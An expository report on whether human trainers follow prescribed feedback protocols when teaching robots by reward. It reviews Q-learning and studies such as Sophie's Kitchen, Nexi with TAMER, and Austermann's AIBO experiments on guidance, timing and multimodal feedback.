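# Can people follow a prescribed feedback protocol when they train a robot by reward?

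## What does a feedback protocol ask of the person who gives the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using a number, called the reward, that scores what it has just done. An engineer usually writes a formula to calculate the reward. In some robot experiments, the reward comes instead from a person, called the human trainer, who watches the robot and presses a button or moves a slider to signal approval or disapproval. This signal is called human-delivered reward. Giving it takes no programming, so people who can't program a robot might still be able to teach one.

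A feedback protocol consists of the instructions and the interface, which together determine what signals the trainer may give, when, about what and with what meaning. The learning algorithm processes every signal as if the trainer had followed the protocol. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal observed untrained people teaching a simulated robot and noted that most earlier work had assumed that the trainer's use of the signals agreed with the algorithm's interpretation of them. This report calls that agreement compliance, and it can be investigated.

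### A robot, a task and an update rule

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how they taught Nexi, a wheeled research robot, to drive up to an object on the floor and stop just in front of it, among other things. A motion-capture system locates the robot and the object, and the learning program reduces this to the distance and angle between them. Those two numbers are the state, the program's whole description of the situation. In each state, Nexi can take one of four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer gives reward with a presentation remote, on which one button sends +1 and another sends −1. The robot's policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each state, and Nexi acquired a good policy for this task in about 27 minutes of active training.

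Nexi learned by a method built for human feedback. The standard method is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, and Nexi's task will do to explain it. Suppose the program sorts distances and angles into a manageable number of bands and keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every action the program corrects one entry:

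Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the robot was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the state it reached. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest table entry for s′ over all actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts compared with immediate reward. The step size α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the old estimate. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest experience and the table's previous estimate.

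The trainer's button press enters the formula only as r. Suppose α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75, the values in the study by Thomaz and colleagues, and every entry starts at zero. Nexi faces the object from two metres away and drives forward, and the trainer presses the plus button. The entry for that action rises to 0.3 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.3. Later the object is on Nexi's left, and Nexi turns left and again faces the object from two metres away. This time the trainer does nothing. The entry for the turn still rises, to 0.3 × (0 + 0.75 × 0.3 − 0) = 0.0675, because the turn led to a state in which one action already has a positive entry. Because value spreads backward in this way, occasional reward can teach a long sequence of actions, but the effect of a press that the trainer meant as something other than reward spreads just as far.

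According to *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the table converges to the optimal values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step size follows a suitable schedule. With a fixed step size the values only come close, as the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* explains. The values are optimal for whatever reward the robot receives. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) states that a standard algorithm can be used with a human trainer only if the feedback is stationary, meaning that the rule behind it does not change, and the trainer intends it as a quantity for the robot to maximise.

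### The six parts of a protocol

A complete feedback protocol specifies six things. Q-learning relies on an assumption about each one, whether or not the experimenter tells the trainer.

| Part | What the protocol settles | What standard Q-learning assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | The device that carries the reward | Everything the trainer wants to convey arrives through it |
| Reference | What the signal is about | The action just taken, in the state where the robot took it |
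| Timing | When the trainer may or must respond | The reward arrives before the next update |
| Scale | The available values and their meaning | The values are quantities that add up |
| Silence | What it means to send nothing | A reward of zero, or a default that the designer chose |
| Standard | Whether the same behaviour always earns the same reward | The rule behind the reward stays constant |

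A button suits the algorithm because it needs almost no interpretation. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a translation step between what a device records and the value that the learner uses. For a slider, this step can just pass the number on. A spoken comment or a grimace needs another model to turn it into a number. An experiment that supplies only a remote has no such model, so a trainer who calls out "no, left!" while holding Nexi's remote changes nothing in the table.

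It is harder to specify what a press refers to. Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that evaluates from feedback that instructs. They also distinguish feedback on one action from feedback on a stretch of behaviour, a whole episode (one run at the task) or the robot's conduct in general. Q-learning accommodates only one of these combinations, an evaluation of the single action just taken. If the trainer sends guidance, a signal meant to influence what the robot does next, the program still puts the number into r and credits it to the previous action.

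Even a perfectly willing trainer would have trouble with timing. People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they have in mind, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 or 2.5 seconds, so most presses would still come during the right action. The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that MacGlashan's group trained, made a new decision every 33 milliseconds. On that robot the same delay covers roughly 6 to 24 decisions, and unmodified Q-learning would reward the wrong one practically every time. Telling trainers to respond at once can't remove their reaction time. Giving reward is also laborious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the trainer has to supply reward at least once per episode, and that learning slows while the robot waits for it.

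The update rule does arithmetic on the rewards, so +50 counts exactly twice as much as +25, but a trainer setting a slider may not mean that. A two-button remote can also misrepresent what the trainer means, because an enthusiastic trainer may press more than once. In the real-time system of MacGlashan's group, presses in quick succession add up, so sending the same reward three times triples it. In Sophie's Kitchen, the simulated cake-baking task that Thomaz and colleagues used, only the latest signal in a cycle counted, so repeating a reward within a cycle had no effect.

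Silence can be interpreted in more ways than any other part of the protocol. Q-learning still updates its values when the trainer is silent. If Nexi's entry for driving forward is 0.3, and the robot drives forward again without a press and reaches a state with no value yet, the entry falls to 0.21. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal report that the kitchen task had a built-in reward of −0.04 in every state short of the goal, which made silence in those states mildly negative. In COACH, the algorithm of MacGlashan's group, silence doesn't change the policy. Metz and colleagues mention that a designer can interpret silence as agreement. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin and colleagues (2014) found that some trainers use silence to indicate that an action was correct, or that it was incorrect.

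The last part, the constant standard, is easy to overlook because it applies to the whole session. A trainer who praises a clumsy approach in the first five minutes and punishes the same approach in the twentieth gives the program two incompatible values for one entry, which ends up between them but closer to the recent one.

Designers often cover all such discrepancies with one general assumption. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) describes it as the assumption that people act noisily but without bias, and rejects it as plainly wrong. Random slips average out over enough button presses, but if a trainer consistently uses the plus button to mean "go on", more data will not reduce the resulting error.

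### Forbidden, unmentioned or invited

The interface makes some rules impossible to break. For example, a trainer with a two-button remote cannot send Nexi a reward of 0.5. In an online experiment by MacGlashan's group, participants trained a virtual dog and gave a slider response after every step, so they had little choice about when to respond or whether to stay silent. Compliance is an open question only for rules that depend on the trainer's cooperation.

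Before calling a trainer's behaviour a departure from the protocol, one has to know whether the protocol forbade it, invited it or didn't mention it. The same act can fall under any of these, as when a trainer tries to steer the robot toward the next object. In Sophie's Kitchen, the experimenters told participants that they could not tell the robot what to do and could only send feedback messages, so steering was forbidden (although some people may have taken "could not" as a description of the equipment). In a revised version that Thomaz and Breazeal describe, a right-click drew a yellow square around an object, and the instructions presented this as a way to direct the robot's attention, so steering this way followed the protocol. If an experimenter hands over a remote and says only "plus is good, minus is bad", the instructions don't cover steering.

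An off-protocol signal is anything the trainer communicates to the robot that the protocol forbids or does not mention. Only the forbidden signals show a failure to comply. The others are still useful to a designer because they show what people do when the protocol gives no instruction.

The trainer's freedom also varies a good deal between experiments. Knox and colleagues stress that Nexi learned from free-form reward, and contrast this with an earlier robot project in which the trainer, one of that project's authors, followed a fixed procedure of giving positive reward for desired actions and negative reward otherwise. That trainer presumably followed the procedure very closely, but this tells us very little about how closely people who did not design the experiment would follow it.

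### Why a trainer departs, and why the log seldom shows it

Trainers depart from a protocol because they misunderstand it, cannot do what it requires, choose to do something else, or face a case it does not cover. Each cause needs its own remedy, since a better explanation helps trainers who misunderstood the protocol but not those who react too slowly to follow it.

Suppose Nexi's log contains a +1 at a moment when the robot has begun to turn away from the object. The log would show the same state, action, time and reward under any of four explanations. The trainer may have thought the plus button meant "keep going". She may have meant to reward the forward movement a moment earlier and pressed the button late. She may have seen the wrong turn and known that the instructions called for a minus, but pressed plus because she believes that learners need encouragement. Or she may have rewarded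 the turn, despite its wrong direction, for being slower and steadier than the previous ones, because nobody had told her whether to judge direction or smoothness.

In the Nexi sessions, the trainer could not do what the protocol required, although he was Knox himself and can hardly have misunderstood the rules. Nearly all the unsuccessful sessions failed because the program's record of what the robot was doing differed from what he believed it was doing. When the robot changed action, there was a lag before any movement became visible. The object also sometimes left the range of the cameras, and the program went on using the object's last known position. It then stored Knox's judgement under a different situation from the one he was judging. To someone who saw only the button presses, he would have looked careless. The team set the action durations long enough for a trainer to target and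 added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost the object.

Telling these reasons apart requires evidence from outside the log. A comprehension test before the session can catch misunderstandings, video can show what the trainer could see, and the text of the instructions shows whether there was a rule. Choice is the hardest to establish because researchers usually have to ask people about it. Thomaz and colleagues logged the time of every action and reward but still relied on interviews to find out what participants had meant by some of their clicks. In interviews, however, people may construct a reason afterwards for something they did without much thought.

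### Studies that check and studies that watch

To measure compliance, an experimenter has to state what the trainer should do and then compare it with what the trainer did. *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) nearly does this. Twenty novices used a slider to reward single movements of a small robot arm that had to reach a point. The researchers had defined the ideal reward in advance as minus 0.01 times the sum of the squared distance to the target and the squared length of the movement, both in millimetres. An arm 30 mm from the target that moves 40 mm therefore gets a reward of −25 whether it moves toward the target or away from it, which few people would guess. Half of the participants practised with the ideal value displayed next to their own slider. Afterwards, their error against the ideal fell by 83%, while the group without this help showed no significant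 change.

The result shows how closely people's feedback matched a formula when they judged one still picture at a time. They did not have to keep up with a moving robot or decide when to respond. The unguided participants never saw the ideal values, so their errors do not count as disobedience.

In most of the literature, researchers watch people teach and describe what they do. Loftin and colleagues studied the strategies that trainers adopt. MacGlashan's group scripted a virtual dog's behaviour to find out whether its earlier behaviour affects the reward people give for a given step. As the paper describes them, the instructions set the goal and explained the slider but gave no rule about whether to consider the dog's earlier behaviour. Such studies are good evidence of the habits people bring to a session, but they don't show how people would have behaved under an explicit rule against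 those habits.

Studies that instruct trainers and then check them are much rarer, partly because a check needs a correct answer for each press, and experimenters mostly use human trainers when nobody can express that answer as a formula. Metz and colleagues observe that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Sun and colleagues could grade their novices because the arm's task was simple enough that they knew the right reward beforehand.

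## Do people use reward only to judge past actions when told to?

Thomaz and colleagues used Sophie's Kitchen, a cake-baking simulation, to check whether people use reward only to judge past actions. They told participants to give feedback, then searched the log for rewards that could hardly be feedback on anything the simulated robot had done, which didn't require knowing the correct reward for every action. Fifteen of the 18 participants had given such rewards. This 2006 study is the main evidence on the question, so its instructions and measures both need a close look.

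### What the participants read

Sophie, the robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. To bake the cake, she has to combine the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. She can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. An example of a successful sequence in Thomaz's doctoral thesis (2006) has 28 actions. Sophie begins by acting more or less at random, so the trainer sees many useless actions before she bakes the first cake.

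The trainer sends reward with the mouse. Pressing the button anywhere on the picture brings up a coloured box. Dragging up makes the box greener and the reward more positive, dragging down makes the box redder and the reward more negative, and releasing the button sends the reward as a number between −1 and +1. The program leaves a short delay after each action, but Sophie does not wait for the trainer to finish.

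The interface also had an object-specific reward. If the trainer pressed the button with the pointer on an object, the object lit up and the program recorded the reward as being about that object. The researchers wanted to see whether people would use it to comment on particular things in the kitchen. The learning algorithm did not take the object into account, so a green box on the bowl changed Sophie's values in the same way as a green box on the floor. Participants did not know this; their instructions said that clicking on an object let Sophie know what the message was about.

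Thomaz's thesis reprints the full instruction sheet, which told participants they were "only allowed to give Sophie feedback". The word "allowed" makes the ban on steering a rule about how participants should behave, which the shorter wording in the published paper leaves open. The sheet used an imaginary remark, "Hey Sophie, this is what I'm talking about...", to explain the object-specific reward. Participants then practised with the mouse and could ask questions, but the thesis describes no test of whether they had understood.

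The participants came from the MIT campus community and answered an email. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with wide variation, so some of them probably knew what a reward signal normally means. Unfortunately, the paper doesn't break the results down by experience. Ignorance would be a less likely explanation for guidance from people who knew the theory. Everyone received at least $5, plus an amount that depended on how well Sophie performed and how quickly she had learned. That gave people a reason to try anything that might speed up her learning, and the payment scheme had no penalty for breaking the rule.

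According to the paper, only one person failed to teach Sophie the task, but a software error cut short four sessions on the first day. Some analyses therefore cover only the 13 people who completed the whole task, while analyses of overall reward behaviour also include the interrupted participants. The paper does not always make clear which group a result covers. Comparisons between early and late parts of a session presumably use only those 13.

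### The empty bowl on the shelf

Thomaz and colleagues first checked whether each object-specific reward was about the last object Sophie had used. A trainer judging a past action should click on that object. For 8 of the 18 people, fewer than half of these rewards were about that object.

This comparison is rough on its own. A trainer who reacts slowly may be judging the action before last, and the log would then record a mismatch even though the reward was ordinary feedback. When Sophie uses the flour on the bowl, two objects are involved, and the paper does not specify which counts as the last one used. Guidance can also be mistaken for feedback. If Sophie has just picked up the flour and the trainer clicks on it to mean "now use that", the reward matches the last object. The count of 8 people who mostly gave guidance could therefore be too high or too low.

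The researchers then looked for a situation where a reward had fewer possible meanings, and chose the moments when Sophie faces the shelf and an empty bowl or tray is on it. The recipe never calls for putting an empty bowl or tray back on the shelf, so praise for the bowl there can't be praise for a step toward the cake and must refer to what Sophie should do with the bowl next. Thomaz and Breazeal explain in their earlier draft why the other objects would not work. Some people had Sophie put things away after use, so a reward for the flour on the shelf might be approval of her tidiness.

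Fifteen of the 18 participants (83%) gave rewards in this situation at least once. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 96%. Well over half of the participants gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way.

Even here, a reward could be feedback on a past action. The paper's argument concerns positive rewards, but the text accompanying the graph refers simply to rewards. If Sophie picks up the empty bowl and puts it straight back, a trainer could reasonably judge that action by giving the bowl a negative reward, shown as a red box. A trainer might also click on the bowl to explain why turning toward the shelf was a good move. And when Sophie finishes a cake, the program clears the kitchen and starts a new round, so a trainer who is slow to praise the tray may click on it after it is back on the shelf, empty. The paper doesn't mention excluding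 such cases.

These explanations could account for one or two stray clicks, and a single click may have been enough to put a person among the 15. They do not easily explain why some people gave a large share of their bowl and tray rewards to empty ones. Many participants also told the researchers afterwards that they had used the object-specific reward to indicate which object Sophie should, or should not, turn to next, which supports the guidance explanation. Some had tried this and concluded that it didn't seem to work.

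The finding concerns only rewards that trainers attached to an object, and participants differed greatly in how often they did that. A general reward, sent by clicking anywhere else, has no object to compare with Sophie's last or next action. Trainers may have sent many of these in anticipation of her next action, or hardly any. The study shows that most participants tried to guide Sophie at some point, but not what proportion of all their rewards was guidance.

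### A broken rule or an unclear one?

The ban on telling Sophie what to do was clear, but it is much less clear whether it covered a green box on the bowl, since the box didn't specify an action. Sophie could pick the bowl up, put it down or use something on it, and the trainer had no way to choose among these actions.

The sheet also never stated that a message had to be about something Sophie had already done. Only the word "feedback" implied this. The explanation of the object-specific reward weakened that implication, because "this is what I'm talking about" fits a request for the bowl at least as well as a comment on its recent use. Participants read on the same sheet that Sophie might need their help several times before she could bake the cake alone. Someone could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still be counted as giving guidance for sending a positive message about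 the bowl.

Thomaz and colleagues say that the instructions clearly presented rewards as feedback. Yet they also write that many people "assumed" the object-specific rewards were directed at the future, which is a misunderstanding. Other participants said in interviews that they did not understand what these rewards meant for the agent. Neither the paper nor the draft mentions anyone who admitted to knowingly breaking the rule, although participants would be unlikely to volunteer this to the experimenter.

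The interviews are weaker evidence than the clicks. The thesis describes a casual conversation without particular questions, while the draft refers to answers people gave when asked about their use of the object-specific rewards. Before the interview, every participant had also filled in a questionnaire, agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "The robot character understood where I was trying to direct it." Another statement referred to "my commands". After rating how well Sophie took direction, people may well describe their earlier clicks as attempts to direct her. The questionnaire can't have influenced the clicks, which came first.

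The designers had hoped people would use the object-specific reward to comment on how Sophie had just used an object, but none of the types of interview answer in the draft describes this. This is odd, because the draft also notes that many of these rewards closely matched the last object. Some people may have used the reward as intended and seen no reason to mention it. Others may have been guiding Sophie's use of the object already in her hands.

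On this evidence, ambiguity in the instructions explains more of the behaviour than disobedience does. The number of deliberate violations is unknown and could be zero. But if the wording had merely been vague, we might expect people to interpret it in many different ways, and a clear majority used reward at least once to ask for a future action. This is nearly as important for a designer as disobedience would be, because people who can point at things will use that ability to make requests unless something stops them.

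Later descriptions make the original rule look more precise than it was. According to *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab web page that summarises the project, participants learned that they could give Sophie periodic feedback "about how she was doing". Those words would have tied reward fairly firmly to the past, but they are not on the sheet. For later experiments the researchers tightened the text, telling participants that they could give feedback messages "after Sophie does an action". Some of these participants also received a separate guidance signal, so a change in their behaviour could come from the wording, the signal or both.

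### More praise than blame

The log contained other patterns the designers had not expected, none of which broke a rule. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that she was simply improving and earning more praise.

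Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. People may treat Sophie as a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on negative rewards because nothing visible happened when they sent one. A −1 only lowers an entry in Sophie's table, so the trainer sees no effect until she returns to the same state.

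Two features of the study's design may also have raised the share of positive rewards. First, when Sophie did something disastrous, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the program automatically sent her a reward of −1. Participants knew this from the sheet, so they had less need to punish the worst mistakes themselves. Successes also earned an automatic positive reward, but they must have been rarer than disasters early in training. Second, a trainer who uses reward to ask for the bowl sends a green box, so some of the positive rewards may be requests rather than praise. The researchers don't report praise and requests separately, nor do they estimate how many of Sophie's early actions deserved approval. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell how large a bias the 69.8% reflects.

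Participants also gave reward more often over the first three quarters of the session. By the third quarter, many were giving about one reward per action or more. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between people. Thomaz and colleagues had expected a decline, because Isbell and colleagues had seen people get used to an interactive teaching task. In the interviews, many participants said they gave more reward once they concluded that it was helping.

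Several trainers described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. That is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside, since the benefit of earlier rewards often becomes visible only when the program starts a new round. The trainers' reasoning was sensible, but their timing was poor for the algorithm, because standard reinforcement learning benefits more from reward early in training. They had no instructions about how often to give reward and could send it whenever they liked.

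By contrast, many people tried object-specific rewards at first but used them less or not at all in the last quarter, and many reported that these rewards "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the algorithm treated them like any other reward. People had noticed by watching Sophie that one statement on their instruction sheet was false in practice, and they changed what they did. They may still have guided her, since a trainer who stops clicking on the bowl can send a general positive reward just as Sophie reaches for it, and this kind of guidance can't be identified from the log.

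### Judging an action before it happens

Knox, Breazeal and Stone (2012) argue in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* that a reward about the future can be a judgement, not only an attempt to influence what the robot does. In informal tests of their own system, they too had noticed that people instructed to give feedback sometimes gave it for actions that had not yet occurred. They suggest that the trainer infers what the robot intends to do and judges that intention. Their examples are a child walking toward a dangerous street and a dog inching toward a steak. Neither has done anything wrong yet, but most people would already sound disapproving.

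If this account is right, a trainer who signals disapproval of an action the robot is about to take believes she is giving feedback, so telling her to give only feedback will not stop her. The experimenter would have to specify when she may give a reward, for instance only after the robot has completed an action.

The account fits better when the trainer can predict what the robot will do next. A robot rolling toward a wall is fairly predictable for the next few seconds. The original Sophie gave little sign of which object she would pick up next, and only in a later version did she look at candidate objects before acting. When a participant rewarded the empty bowl on the shelf, it seems more likely that they were making a request than judging Sophie's plans. After several rounds, though, a trainer might well have learned to predict her next move.

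Knox and his co-authors redesigned their learning method, TAMER, to accept such rewards. TAMER builds a model that predicts how the trainer will reward each action in each situation, and the robot chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. In the new version, Nexi, the wheeled robot, says its next planned action aloud while it carries out the current one. The trainer has a positive and a negative button for the current action and another pair for the announced action. Suppose Nexi is moving forward and says "left". If the trainer presses the negative button for the announced action, the program records a negative reward for turning left in the state it expects Nexi to reach, and it scores the forward movement separately. In principle, Nexi can learn to avoid a harmful turn without making it.

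The extra buttons make the protocol include feedback that would otherwise depart from it. Trainers also have to decide during the session which pair of buttons each reaction belongs to, and the 2012 paper doesn't establish whether they can do that reliably. It is a short late-breaking conference report that demonstrates the method on simple movements, such as facing the trainer and keeping a set distance. A comparison of training with and without the extra buttons was planned but had not yet been done. The paper's evidence about trainers is an informal observation that agrees with the kitchen study, for which it offers a plausible explanation.

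According to *Asymmetric interpretations of positive and negative human feedback*, a 2007 paper from the laboratory that built Sophie's Kitchen, negative feedback concerns both what the learner has done and what the trainer intends it to do next. A red box after Sophie picks up the spoon too early can mean both that the choice was bad and that she should put the spoon back. Even when the trainer follows the instructions fully, sending the feedback at the right time and about the right action, a program that only lowers a value misses the second meaning.

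People also act ahead of time when nobody has told them to judge only past actions. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work by its own research group in which people could correct a robot. They tended to intervene earlier when the robot appeared more competent, and they sometimes made unnecessary corrections. Because they were invited to give corrections rather than reward, the result doesn't show whether people would obey such an instruction. It does suggest that the timing of a person's reaction depends partly on what she expects from the robot, which makes it a poor guide to the action she has in mind.

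### One study in several publications

The findings from the kitchen look more heavily replicated than they are, because a reader who counts publications could easily mistake one group of 18 people for several. Those 18 participants appear in the paper, the draft and Thomaz's thesis. *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, describes the same platform and the same main observations, that people use reward for guidance as well as feedback and that they adjust to the learner. Another 2006 paper, in which Thomaz and colleagues present the guidance result, adds a second user study, but that study tested whether Sophie learns better when the program accepts guidance.

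In later experiments in the same kitchen, researchers have mostly tried to build a better teaching system. In *Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) gave the teacher full control over the robot's actions and treated reward as implicit. They found that learning was safer and faster than with interactive reinforcement learning. Because their system is designed for people to direct the robot, it cannot show whether people would follow a rule against doing so.

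A proper repetition would not be hard to design. Two groups would play the original game with its object-specific reward. One group would get the old instructions. The other would read that every reward refers to the last thing Sophie did, and would answer a few questions to check that they understood. The experimenter would count positive rewards for empty bowls and trays on the shelf, leaving out the first moments after the kitchen resets. If the count stayed high among people who had answered the questions correctly, ambiguous instructions would no longer explain it. The laboratory's follow-up studies changed the wording but pursued other questions, and none appears to have made this comparison.

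## Do people add speech, touch and facial expression that the protocol does not ask for?

The Sophie's Kitchen log recorded what participants did with the mouse, but not what they said aloud. Trainers have more ways to go beyond the protocol when a physical robot is in the room, because they can talk to it, pat it, point at things or frown.

Few studies have told trainers to use one channel and then counted the feedback they gave through others. Austermann (2010) did this in a pilot study for her doctoral thesis, *Learning to Understand Multimodal Commands and Feedback for Human-Robot Interaction*. Her counts are the most direct evidence on the question, although only four people took part.

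### Told to touch, people talked as well

The participants were male graduate students with no experience of entertainment or service robots. They had to get AIBO, Sony's dog-shaped robot, to move coloured bricks to the places shown on a deck of cards. A hidden operator controlled AIBO and deliberately made it err by missing a brick, walking towards the wrong one or lying down. Participants told the robot what to do and praised or punished it as it worked.

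They gave these rewards under three rules, in an order that varied from person to person. Under the touch rule, touching AIBO's head sensor meant praise and touching its back sensor meant blame. Under the second rule, participants chose their own signals, had them recorded before starting, and had to use only those. Under the third, they could give reward however they liked. Austermann sorted the rewards in the videos by whether they matched the instructions.

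| | Touch | Self-chosen signal | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards given | 44 | 48 | 49 |
| Exactly as instructed | 19 | 23 | – |
| As instructed, with something added | 17 | 18 | – |
| Something else instead | 8 | 7 | – |
| Robot's good actions that received a reward | 34.7% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Robot's bad actions that received a reward | 80.5% | 86.3% | 96.4% |

None of the four people kept to the prescribed signals throughout. They gave exactly the prescribed reward 43% of the time under the touch rule and 48% of the time with their own signals. Under the touch rule, when they added something, they usually added speech, such as "very good!" with a touch on the head, and when they replaced the prescribed signal, they usually only spoke.

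If a robot senses only touch, replacing touch with another signal does more harm than adding one. Such a robot would have registered the 36 of 44 rewards that included touch, even if the trainer also said "very good!" It would have missed the other 8, and its program would have responded as if the trainer had given no feedback.

These percentages are a poor guide to how people in general would behave. Even a result of four out of four has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to about 40%. Austermann doesn't break the counts down by person, so one talkative participant may account for many of the departures.

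The participants also punished far more readily than they praised, the reverse of what Thomaz and colleagues saw with Sophie in the kitchen. Two participants said they wouldn't want to reward a real robot for just doing its job. Sophie was a pupil, whereas AIBO played a service robot that tidied a room, and people may think a servant needs less encouragement. In her next experiments, Austermann gave participants the impression that the robot was learning from them.

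### What the instruction sheets allowed

According to the thesis, participants under the first two rules had explicit instructions to give no other kind of reward. The instruction sheets in the appendix confirm this for only one of the two rules. On the sheet for self-chosen signals, Austermann asked people to stick to their choice and not to change it once the experiment had begun. The sheet for the touch rule states which sensor to touch for praise and which for blame, but it doesn't forbid anything else. The experimenter may have forbidden other rewards aloud.

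Participants also had some reason to think that talking would work. A general sheet allowed them to use their voice freely to instruct the robot, and an operator made AIBO act on what they said. A participant who had just called "go left" and seen AIBO turn left could reasonably suppose that it would also recognize "good dog". The touch sheet defined reward as all feedback about whether the robot was performing correctly, so a participant might have concluded that spoken praise counted.

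The rule about self-chosen signals is the better test of obedience because people had little reason to find signals they had picked themselves unnatural. They followed it only slightly more often. But all four people had chosen spoken words, which one combined with clapping for praise and another with a touch on the head. People could therefore break this rule by using a new phrase as well as a new channel, and Austermann doesn't distinguish between the two.

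Her observations suggest one reason why participants did not keep to the signal they had chosen. The "lazy" mistakes, when AIBO sat down, lay down or walked very slowly, were especially likely to provoke a punishment other than the agreed one. Participants had presumably pictured an ordinary error when they recorded their signal, and wanted a different tone for a robot that lay down during the task. In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks*, Austermann and Yamada similarly conclude from their exploratory work that the feedback people give during an interaction differs from what they would record in advance.

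Restricting the signal may also reduce how much feedback people give. Participants responded to 96.4% of AIBO's bad actions when they could do as they liked and to 80.5% under the touch rule. They also disliked the touch rule. On a five-point scale where 5 meant full agreement, they gave it 1.65 for letting them instruct the robot naturally, compared with 4.75 for free reward. (The printed questionnaire used 1 for full agreement, so Austermann presumably reversed the scores.) But when asked how they would like to give feedback to a real service robot, they rated the self-chosen signal highest, at 4.0, compared with 3.5 for free reward. This suggests that they did not mind a fixed signal as long as they could choose it, though there were only four participants.

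### No instructions in two of the games

Austermann's larger study of feedback had ten participants, all graduate students or employees at a research institute in Tokyo. They taught AIBO four tasks, three of them simple games on a large screen. They did not know that AIBO already had the rules of the games and was making good and bad moves to provoke praise and blame. Participants were invited to use voice, gesture and the robot's touch sensors freely.

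Participants gave 78.37% of the 2,409 rewards by speech, 20.92% by touch and 0.71% by gesture. Individual shares of speech ranged from 52% to 98%. Austermann's counting method somewhat favours speech, because every utterance counted as a separate reward, even a repetition, while several touches counted as one if the hand stayed near the sensor. Participants often used gestures to tell the robot what to do, but hardly ever to judge it.

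All participants were free to use these channels, so the percentages are evidence of what people preferred, not of whether they would follow a protocol. They do indicate how much feedback a button would miss. While AIBO waited for a response to an action, participants gave it an average of 3.43 rewards, usually one touch and one to four utterances. They also varied their words, using on average about 12 expressions for praise and 13 for blame, although one person used a single phrase for each.

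In two of the games, however, the researchers asked participants to give only positive and negative feedback, with no instructions about which move to make, according to the thesis. These games were Pairs, in which AIBO turned over two cards at a time to find matching pictures, and Connect Four, which it played against a computer. Participants in Sophie's Kitchen had almost the same rule. Austermann could have checked for violations in about five and a half hours of recordings from the whole study, but her results include no count of instructions in either game, so we don't know whether people obeyed.

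The written rules also differed between the two games. On the sheet for Pairs, she asked people to teach the robot "without giving commands". The sheet for Connect Four only describes the task as giving feedback on good and bad moves. Pointing at a column in Connect Four would have broken the rule as the thesis describes it, but the sheet did not explicitly forbid it.

People may have broken the protocol by giving instructions. In the pilot, they often repeated their last instruction when Austermann expected a reward, and the reward rule made no noticeable difference to this. In the games, some participants occasionally repeated a command in a stricter tone before, or instead of, giving other negative feedback. Austermann doesn't say which games this happened in. It would have broken the rule in Pairs but not in the unrestricted tasks.

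In Connect Four, participants also often couldn't tell whether a move was good, so their feedback became sparse and tentative, with remarks such as "Is this good?" Banning instructions could not have solved this problem. With a two-button remote, participants would have had to guess or stay silent, and the log would not have shown their doubt.

Austermann's third experiment, with 16 employees of the Honda Research Institute Japan, could also have measured compliance. In its first phase, the robot pointed at objects on a screen and asked what they were, and participants had to answer with only the name, such as "ball" rather than "this is a ball". With 18 objects and ten repetitions each, the phase called for up to 2,880 answers that could have been checked against this rule. Austermann left this speech out of her analysis because the rule had restricted it.

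### Speaking before the action is over

In Austermann's games, AIBO finished its move and then signalled that it was waiting, which made it easy to give feedback at the right moment. People may not wait if they can speak whenever they like. Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008), in *How people talk when teaching a robot*, observed people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The participants were meant to use speech but had no script. They spoke before the dinosaur finished its actions, and they often spoke with intense emotion. What they said also varied with how well the dinosaur had performed so far.

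Kim and colleagues divide this speech into three phases: direction before the robot acts, guidance while it shows what it intends to do, and feedback after it has finished. Suppose the dinosaur has to knock down the blue building. "Get the blue one" is direction, "No, no, not that one!" as the dinosaur leans towards the red building is guidance, and "Well done!" after the blue one has fallen is feedback. Only the feedback fits the reward term in Q-learning. Knox, Breazeal and Stone gave Nexi's trainer a second pair of buttons for early judgements like "No, no, not that one!"

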